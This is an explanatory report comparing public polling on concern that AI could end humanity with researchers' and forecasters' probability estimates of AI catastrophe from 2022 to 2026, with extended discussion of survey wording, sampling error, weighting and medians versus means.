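# Public concern about AI extinction and expert estimates of AI catastrophe since 2023

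## What pollsters and forecasters each measure

Many people read recent polls in the United States and Britain as evidence of a growing fear that artificial intelligence will end humanity. They also believe that AI researchers and forecasters put the odds of such a disaster about where they did in 2023. In April 2023, 46% of US adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed that October gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

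The 46% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningless number. It doesn't show that the public is nine times as worried as the experts.

### A share of people and a probability

A concern share is the percentage of poll respondents who say they are very or somewhat concerned about an outcome. Respondents to YouGov's poll chose one of five answers and did not give a number; 19% chose "very concerned" and 27% chose "somewhat concerned". A probability estimate is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a respondent gives an outcome. The 5% figure is the median of 1,321 such estimates.

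Concern about an outcome depends on both how likely people think it is and how bad they think it would be, and a single question about concern cannot separate the two. Even if every American put the chance of extinction at exactly 5%, the share who said they were concerned could be almost anything, because people differ in how much a 5% chance worries them. Grace and colleagues had the same problem when they asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved. They wrote that they could not tell whether people considered a worrying scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

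In a second poll that April, YouGov asked about likelihood and concern separately. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 46% were concerned about it. For an act of God, 62% thought it likely but only 42% were concerned. The close match for AI may therefore be a coincidence, and the share of people who are concerned is an unreliable guide to how likely people think extinction is.

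Researchers can turn probability estimates into a share by counting the respondents at or above some threshold. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. A journalist could accurately report from the same survey that researchers put the risk at 5% or that nearly half of them see a serious risk, though the second report would sound much more like the public's 46%.

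The share of people who are concerned therefore can't be compared directly with an average probability estimate. Their trends can be compared to some extent, because we can check whether each went up or down, but the two respond differently to the same change in opinion. Suppose people call themselves "somewhat concerned" once their private estimate passes 2%. If a tenth of the population moves from 1% to 3%, the concerned share rises by ten percentage points, while the average estimate rises by only 0.2 points. If someone who was already concerned moves from 5% to 40%, the average rises but the concerned share stays the same.

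Measuring a trend also requires asking the same question in the same way more than once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single moment, so comparing different surveys can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern about a potential threat to human survival at 73% in September 2026, but its wording differs from YouGov's, so the difference between 46% and 73% doesn't measure change. In Britain, YouGov (2023) counts the people who name AI as a top threat to human survival, which is a different measure because AI competes with other threats. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll in which 27% of US voters called extinction from AI likely while 6% ranked AI among their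 two top issues, so even within one poll, the level of public alarm can look high or low depending on the question.

### Median and mean

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Suppose five people estimate the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 12%. The median is 5% and the mean is 6%. If the highest estimate changes from 12% to 92%, the median is still 5%, but the mean rises to 22%.

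Real surveys of AI risk look like the second case. On the question with the 5% median, the mean among researchers was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Forecasting organisations usually report medians for this reason. But a median doesn't show how much the answers vary, and here the middle half of them spanned 19 percentage points, nearly four times the median.

### What the outcome is

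Extinction means the death of all humans. YouGov's question about the end of the human race matches that definition, but several of the expert estimates cover broader outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so researchers' estimates would include outcomes in which humans survive under the control of machines. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where experts and skilled forecasters estimated and debated risks to humanity, the organisers counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

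In casual conversation, people in the AI industry call their personal estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, which would be more than 800 million people today. Other researchers use the word for far smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level between 2025 and 2030. By contrast, the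 median estimate for catastrophe in the stricter sense is a few per cent. Most of this apparent disagreement among experts may come from the different definitions.

Many of the estimates are also conditional, meaning that they give the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens first. In one question, Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then asked how good or bad the result would be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert gave 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one.

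To get from conditional estimates to an overall one, a forecaster weights each by the chance of its condition. Imagine a forecaster who holds exactly those two numbers, thinks that the slow and rapid worlds are the only possibilities, and gives the rapid one a 25% chance. The overall estimate is then

$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 2\% = 4\%.$$

If news about AI leads this forecaster to put the chance of rapid progress at 50%, their overall estimate rises to 6%, even though neither conditional estimate has changed. An expert can therefore become more worried while their conditional estimates stay the same.

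### Who counts as an expert

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is usually called the AI Impacts survey, after the research group that runs it. Grace and colleagues sought people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They found working e-mail addresses for about 18,500 researchers, offered each $50 to take part, and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to accept, and the team's checks found no large skew among those who answered. The respondents know the technology well but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, have no known skill at forecasting.

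The Forecasting Research Institute instead picks the experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, and the institute also puts many of the same questions to members of the public. The main advantage of a standing panel is that the organisers can ask the same people again. When two surveys reach different people, a change in the median may only reflect who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) highlights LEAP's repeated questioning as a way to tell changes of mind from noise.

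LEAP and the XPT also include superforecasters, people chosen for their highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Those forecasts were about near-term events, mostly in politics and world affairs, and nobody knows how well the skill carries over to forecasts for 2100. The estimate depends heavily on which group is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median subject expert in the XPT gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster, and that the two groups differed most on AI.

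Selection effects may explain some of that gap. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and the risk of extinction from AI is a central concern of that movement. Experts also dropped out far more often (51% against 19%), and one reader of the announcement suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. This is a guess, but it is a good reason not to treat the experts in any of these data as a fair sample of people who know about AI.

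Users of forecasting websites are the most loosely defined group. Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and submit a probability, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, so expertise here means at most a good score. The site combines its users' forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus sharply distinguishes this from opinion polling, because a forecast eventually proves right or wrong and is scored, while a poll question about worry has no right answer. The distinction is less clear for extinction, since no forecaster would be alive to be scored for predicting it correctly.

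Some well-known people who belong to none of these groups have also given estimates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 25%. These estimates are widely reported and may influence the public, but they come from people journalists chose to ask, and Hinton calls any such estimate a gut feeling.

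### How a poll arrives at 46%

YouGov surveys members of an opt-in panel rather than telephoning random households. Any adult may sign up, and members earn points, worth a little money, for answering surveys. People who join such a panel differ from people who don't, so YouGov corrects for the difference in two steps.

The first is matching. The pollster draws a random sample of the target population from a high-quality source, then looks in the panel for one or more members who resemble each person in the sample (Imagining the Digital Future, a US research centre, 2026). For its second AI poll of April 2023, YouGov drew the random sample from the American Community Survey, a large government survey.

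Pollsters then weight the responses to match the population. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the country but only 10% of the respondents, each young respondent counts double and the others count for slightly less than one. YouGov weighted that poll by age, gender, race, education, past voting and party, among other things. Weighting by age matters for AI in particular, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI and only 30% of those aged 65 or over. A sample with too many young people would overstate the national figure.

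Weighting can correct only the imbalances that the pollster measures, as YouGov's *Methodology* acknowledges. AI use may be an unmeasured imbalance. In the same April poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If people who join online panels use AI more than others of the same age and education, the published share of people who are concerned will be somewhat too high, and none of the weights listed above would correct it.

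The margin of error does not cover this problem. It describes only how far a result would bounce around if the pollster repeated the survey with fresh samples. For a simple random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the usual margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a result of 46% among 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is the margin YouGov reported. For the 20,810 people in the first April poll, it would be about 0.7 points, though weighting widens it a little. A change between two polls is less certain than either result alone. If each poll has 1,000 people, the change has to exceed roughly 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many of the year-to-year changes in public concern about AI are around that size.

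An opt-in panel's margin of error rests on an assumption, because nobody drew the members at random. The Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* calls it a "modeled" margin for that reason. Pew compared opt-in samples with 24 benchmarks. With one of the better weighting methods, increasing the sample from 2,000 respondents to 8,000 cut the average margin from 1.9 points to 0.5. The typical total error, which includes bias, fell only from 6.4 points to 6.2, because nearly all of it was bias, which a larger sample does not reduce.

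When one company repeats a question with the same method, the rise or fall in the results is better evidence than the level in any single year, provided the panel has not changed. If YouGov's panel overstates concern by five points in both 2023 and 2026, for example, the difference between the two years is still right.

### Five explanations of the gap

If the public has grown more worried while expert estimates have not changed, there are five main possible explanations. The gap may come from the questions, because pollsters ask the public about concern and forecasters ask experts for odds. The public may have responded to warnings and news, such as the statements by Anthropic researchers that Axios covered in September 2026. Politics and distrust of AI companies may have driven the rise. In *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, YouGov found that concern rose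 from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Experts may have had no reason to change their estimates, if progress in those years was roughly what they had expected. Or experts may have been slow to update, or have changed their minds in ways that don't affect the median.

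## Public concern in the United States and Britain, 2023 to 2026

American concern about extinction from AI fell after 2023 but had recovered by the spring of 2026. The best evidence comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The only change in wording was that by 2026 YouGov spelled out "artificial intelligence".

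| Fieldwork | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all | Not sure | Concern share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 23% | 17% | 13% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 11% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | – | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 37% |
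| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | – | – | – | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 22% | 16% | 18% | 45% |

The April 2023 figures come from YouGov's first poll, the November 2023 figures from YouGov (2023), the two 2025 figures from YouGov (2025), and the latest from YouGov's *AI* (2026). The 36% figure comes from *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, an article on the marketing trade site MarketingProfs. That figure is almost certainly from the same YouGov series, because the article's description matches YouGov's wording and YouGov ran an AI survey in December 2024.

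The second and third readings are a year apart, so it's unclear when in that year most of the fall happened. It's also unclear whether 46% was already high compared with earlier levels, because YouGov only started asking that month.

### Which changes exceed sampling error

For 1,099 respondents, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.96 points. YouGov reports 3.8, because weighting makes a sample less precise. In the 2026 poll some respondents counted for five people and others for a twentieth of one, so the result depended heavily on a few people's answers. A standard approximation multiplies the simple margin by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights. YouGov gives that as 0.809, so

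$$2.96 \times \sqrt{1+0.809^2} = 3.8.$$

The margin of error for the difference between two such polls is $\sqrt{3.8^2+3.8^2}$, or about 5.4 points. The table below uses the same method for the main changes, assuming that the March 2025 poll had about 1,100 respondents and that weighting widened the 2023 margins by the same proportion.

| Period | Change in concern share | Margin on the change | Larger than the margin? |
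|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | −3 | 3.0 | Borderline |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 | 4.7 | Yes |
| Late 2024 to March 2025 | +1 | 5.4 | No |
| March to June 2025 | +6 | 5.4 | Narrowly |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | +2 | 5.4 | No |
| Late 2024 to April 2026 | +9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| April 2023 to April 2026 | −1 | 3.9 | No |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024. The margin of error on that difference is 3.9 points, so the fall is well established.

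The change from March to June 2025 is weaker evidence of a recovery on its own, since the reported six-point rise could be about five points before rounding. Averaging the polls in pairs gives stronger evidence. The readings for late 2024 and March 2025 average 36.5%, and the next two average 44%. The difference is 7.5 points with a margin of error of 3.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 44% is two points below the first reading, a difference with a margin of error of 2.8. Up to April 2026, the series contains no evidence that Americans had become more concerned than they were three years earlier.

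The share who were "very concerned" was 19%, 18%, 16% and 18% in the four waves with a breakdown by level of concern. The differences are within sampling error.

Although the 2023 result was borderline, the breakdown also indicates that concern had probably started to decline within months of the first poll. Between April and November, the share who were "not at all concerned" rose from 17% to 23%, more than twice the margin of error for that change. By November more people were unconcerned (47%) than concerned (43%), whereas in April concerned people had led by six points.

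### How comparable the waves are

YouGov surveyed US adults in 2023 but had switched to adult citizens by June 2025. This change probably matters little. If, for example, noncitizens made up 7% of adults and 60% of them were concerned in April 2023, leaving them out would have lowered the national figure from 46% to 45%.

The share answering "not sure" grew from 13% to 18%, a bigger difference and one too large for sampling error to explain. Some people who once held an opinion may have lost confidence in it, or the later surveys may simply have drawn more undecided answers. Among those with an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% that November and 54% in April 2026, the same pattern of dip and recovery as when the undecided are included.

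The survey context also changed. YouGov published the 2023 results as a single question, but in the 2026 document the question comes thirtieth, after items on deepfakes, harmful weapons, conscious machines and the use of deadly force. YouGov left another 55 questions out of that document. If respondents saw the questions in the printed order, the earlier items could have made them more worried, or fatigue from a long survey could have led them to choose "not sure". Either effect would distort the comparison with 2023 more than comparisons between the recent waves.

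A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the "how concerned" wording is ambiguous and probably biases the answers. If the bias is constant, it would affect the measured level of concern more than the trend.

### Other worries about AI

The recovery in 2025 coincided with growing pessimism about AI in general. In December 2024, 34% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. YouGov found that this share had risen to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five percentage points.

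The same people answered all the questions, so these results support one another less than they seem to. If the June sample contained too many worried people, every measure would have risen at once. YouGov's next poll, in April 2026, is evidence against this because it used a fresh sample. It found that 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, and strong concern about each of the four harms was within one percentage point of its June 2025 level. The turn against AI in 2025 therefore seems to have been real, but on these measures it had stopped by the following spring.

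Unlike concern about extinction, the share of workers concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay barely changed. It was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. The late 2024 survey may be an exception, since MarketingProfs reported that 72% were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours. If that figure covers the same group, at most 28% of workers were concerned, which suggests an unusually calm sample. But concern about extinction was almost equally low in the late 2024 survey and the March 2025 poll, so one unusual sample can't explain the whole dip.

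In April 2026, fewer people were concerned about extinction than about any of the 15 other possible effects of AI that YouGov asked about using the same answer scale. Total concern was 45% for extinction, while for the other effects it ranged from 65%, for the reinforcement of social biases, to 81%, for deepfakes and the loss of privacy.

Another pollster, Pew Research Center (2026), found little change over the following months. It asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a two-point change could easily be chance. The question doesn't mention extinction, but the responses show no sign of a surge in alarm before the late summer of 2026.

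### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, as AI industry leaders publicly warned about the technology, several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival. The results sounded much more alarming than YouGov's 45%.

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The majority in the headline depends on including the "moderate" answers. The two strongest answers total 37%, and there is no obvious reason to count a "moderate" risk as fear of extinction, since someone who puts the chance at 3% might well choose that answer.

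CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they would rather slow the development of AI than stop it. Harm to people covers far more than extinction, so this majority also includes people who worry about a malfunctioning medical system.

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Much of the concern about survival may therefore be fear of what other people will do with AI.

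In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The warnings may have raised fears about survival without changing these expectations, but the only comparison over time in Quinnipiac's summary points to stable opinion.

### Why the wordings cannot form one trend

The table below lists these polls with some earlier ones. It includes a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, in which 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

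| Poll | Date | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Likelihood that AI wipes out humanity | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov | February to March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| YouGov | March to April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% concerned |
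| The Argument | May to June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

These figures probably don't form a single trend. Together, they would show belief in an AI catastrophe rising by nine points after 2023, halving in the eight months after October 2025, and then more than doubling by September 2026. Answers to YouGov's repeated question don't suggest such swings, with concern at 43% in June 2025 and 45% in April 2026.

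The drop from 53% to 27% is the clearest warning against treating differences between polls as changes of opinion, because both polls reported the share of people who thought the outcome likely. Jain reported the lower figure from a poll of 3,008 registered voters, a narrower group than all adults. "Go extinct" is also more exact than "destroy humanity", which some people may take to include the collapse of civilisation. These differences may not explain the whole 26-point drop, but they make it impossible to say how much of it was a change of opinion.

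YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were about any technology ending the human race. It found that 41% were concerned, including 14% who were very concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI alone. The broader question should have produced the higher share, because everyone who worries that AI will end humanity should also worry that some technology will. The four-point difference is within sampling error, but if it is real, people were answering with whatever the wording brought to mind.

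The answers each poll offered may also explain part of the gap between them. In April 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's fell outside its four main answers. Excluding these people raises the share who are concerned to 54% in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's. This narrows the gap from 28 points to 20, so the handling of undecided people could account for more than a quarter of it.

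A good part of the remaining gap probably comes from what each poll asked about. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about future systems that *could potentially threaten* human survival. Someone who thinks that AI will probably be dangerous but that people will control it could truthfully express concern to Quinnipiac and little or none to YouGov. The events of September may have added to the gap, but these polls cannot separate their effect from that of the wording.

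### Britain and the ranking of threats

There is less British evidence on extinction, and the data covering several years come from a different kind of question. YouGov gives people a list of possible causes of human extinction and asks them to pick the most likely. In 2023 the share of Britons who picked AI rose by ten percentage points. Even if each poll had only 1,000 respondents, that rise would be roughly twice the sampling error.

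The jump is also relevant to the American figures because it covers the period from an earlier date to 2023. If American opinion moved in the same way, concern had already risen when YouGov first asked its US question. The 46% would then be a peak, and a return to it in 2026 would put concern well above its level before 2023.

In 2025 YouGov asked the ranking question in several countries, and between 9% and 16% of people in each picked AI. Britain's share had just risen by ten points in 2023, so it must have been at least 10% then. It could therefore have risen by at most six more points by 2025, and it may have fallen.

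The United States was at the top of that range. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens that August, 16% included AI among up to three likely causes of extinction. It came fifth:

| Cause | Share of Americans choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 16% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% |
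| A religious apocalypse | 12% |

Two months earlier, 43% of Americans had been concerned that AI would end the human race. The two results are compatible, because people can worry about AI and still think nuclear war more likely. The limit of three choices doesn't fully explain AI's low rank. The percentages for all the named causes and "other" add up to 208, and 10% of respondents answered "don't know", so those who made a choice picked about 2.3 causes on average. Many of them could have added AI without dropping another cause.

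Adults under 30 were more likely to pick AI than those aged 65 or over (21% compared with 11%). YouGov found the same age pattern for concern in 2023. But AI's place in a ranking can change even if people are just as worried about AI, for instance when a nuclear crisis pushes it down the list.

In September 2026, after a week of public warnings, YouGov polled Britons about AI again. The headline, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, describes a rise in worry about AI in general, which could be about jobs, misinformation or many things other than extinction. On 10 September YouGov (2026) also asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect".

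That wording measures something different from the ranking. One person may call a 1% chance realistic because it's worth preparing for, while another may call a 10% chance unrealistic because it probably won't happen. Even if most Britons called the prospect realistic, the result couldn't be added to the ranking series, and a question asked only once can't show a trend. The jump in 2023 is therefore still the strongest evidence that British views on extinction have changed.

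### How far late 2026 exceeds 2023

YouGov's September 2026 results allow a more direct comparison for the United States. The 19-point rise among liberals and the one-point fall among conservatives are enough to roughly estimate the national change.

Suppose that liberals make up 30% of adults, conservatives 35%, and moderates and the undecided the remaining 35%. If this last group did not change its views, national concern rose by

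$$0.30 \times 19 + 0.35 \times (-1) + 0.35 \times 0 \approx 5.4 \text{ points}.$$

If concern rose half as much among moderates and the undecided as among liberals, the national rise was nearly nine points. The starting point is also uncertain, because YouGov found 46% concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November. Given both uncertainties, national concern in the new wave was roughly 48% to 55%, two to nine points above the April 2023 figure.

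YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports rising concern in its title, though about AI's risks in general. The party results from its poll, taken the same month, on 18 to 21 September, imply that about 42% of Americans considered those risks very serious.

With a sample of about 1,100 Americans, YouGov would need to find at least 50% concerned for the rise since April 2023 to exceed sampling error. Most of the estimated range is above 50%, so late 2026 is probably a new high for this question. But even 55% would be well below the 63% and 73% that other pollsters found that month with different questions.

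## Expert and forecaster estimates, 2022 to 2026

Far fewer surveys have tracked experts' views on extinction than the public's, and most widely quoted expert figures come from questions asked only once. The main exception is the AI Impacts survey, whose median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI a 5% chance in both 2022 and 2023. By spring 2026, AI Impacts had published no results from a later round.

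### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and from 5 to 24 October 2023, according to the journal version of the paper by Grace and colleagues. In 2022 it invited people who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 took part. The 2023 round added four venues and drew 2,778 participants. Mostly different people answered each year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, so the results show opinion before and after AI became a mass product.

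The survey had two kinds of question about the worst outcomes. One was the conditional question about machines that outperform people at every task, in which participants divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was a direct question about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It had two versions in 2022 and three in 2023, which differed only in the cause they named or in having a deadline. No participant saw more than one version.

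| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
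| The same from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| The same from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Every median that AI Impacts measured twice was the same both times. The direct questions are weak evidence of stability, though, because so few people answered them in 2022. For "future AI advances", the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues give are 22.1 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023, so the margin of error on the change in the mean is

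$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{22.1^2}{149}+\frac{23^2}{1321}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}.$$

The mean rose by half a point. A real change of two or three points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

Many more researchers answered the question about long-run effects, and the answers to it did change. The share who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points, more than twice the margin of error of about 4.5 points, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The mean for "extremely good" outcomes also fell, so researchers seem to have moved probability from both extremes towards the middle and may not have become more hopeful.

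The median did not reflect this change because many respondents gave the same round numbers. If just over 2% more of the respondents had answered 10% or higher in 2022, the median would have been about 10%. The answers a year later were clearly less pessimistic but had the same median.

The differences between wordings were larger than most of the changes over time. The question about extinction from losing control of AI produced higher estimates than the question about extinction from AI advances, with a median of 10% against 5%, even though the second outcome includes the first and so must be at least as likely. The 2023 means differed by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of 2.3, and AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of people is an unlikely explanation. Naming loss of control as the cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

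As with the public polls, comparing results from different surveys can suggest a false trend. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers about AI's long-run effects and found a median of 5% for "extremely bad". In 2019 another team put the question to 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their median was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. Treated as one series, the medians would show fear of AI falling by more than half between 2016 and 2019, then returning to its 2016 level by 2022. A difference in how the two teams recruited or surveyed people could have produced the same pattern.

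Critics have also suspected that worried researchers were more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the best reply, which is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page, so few can have quit when extinction came up. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher medians, which would make the published figure slightly too low. Nonresponse by the other 85% could still have biased the result, but these findings make it unlikely that a committed minority produced the 5%.

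The same researchers changed their forecasts of the speed of progress a great deal. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2060; in 2023, the date was 2047. None of the extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated has a deadline, so a researcher could expect such machines 13 years sooner without changing any of those answers. The version with a 100-year limit might have picked up the shift, but AI Impacts asked it only in 2023.

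### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Almost all of the questions stay the same from round to round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A third set of results so soon after the first two would therefore be the best available test of whether researchers' estimates have stayed flat.

Results from the 2024 survey have been slow to appear. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked other forum users for newer data than the 2023 survey's. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. That October, she and her colleagues published a journal article that covered only 2022 and 2023, with comparisons to 2016. Writers in 2026 who cite AI researchers' opinions are usually citing answers from October 2023.

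### What the XPT found about AI

The XPT provides another baseline from before 2023, as its participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute published the medians for AI in a post with Rose Hadshar. The table shows them beside the medians for all causes, because secondary sources often quote two of the all-cause medians, 6% and 1%, as estimates for AI.

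| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The 6% and 1% figures are for any cause, so quoting them as the risk from AI doubles the experts' estimate and more than doubles the superforecasters'. The expert figures also come from different groups. Those for AI are from about 30 AI specialists, while the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for any cause are from experts in all the tournament's fields.

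The AI experts' median is very imprecise because so few of them answered. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' extinction estimate. If the institute reran the tournament today with 30 new AI experts and their median was 6%, double the old figure, that would not prove that expert opinion had changed. The superforecasters' estimate is more precise, with an interval of 0.10% to 0.75%, because 88 of them answered.

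The scoring method adds to the doubt about the level of the experts' estimates. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay out a prize, so the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. The five AI experts who did this best gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, far below the medians of 12% and 3% for all the AI experts. This could mean that better forecasters see less risk. Hadshar and the institute also suggest that the superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small social circle and know one another's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts have so far done about equally well on questions with known answers.

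In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The experts who answered gave 6%, compared with 2% for extinction from AI without that condition. The superforecasters gave 1%, compared with 0.225%. Both groups' overall estimates therefore depended heavily on whether AGI would arrive.

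### The LEAP panel in 2026

The most recent expert figures come from the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP uses the XPT's definition of catastrophe and the same three dates. However, in its write-up the institute highlights estimates conditional on slow or rapid AI progress, whereas XPT participants were asked for a single overall probability.

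| AI catastrophe by | XPT AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

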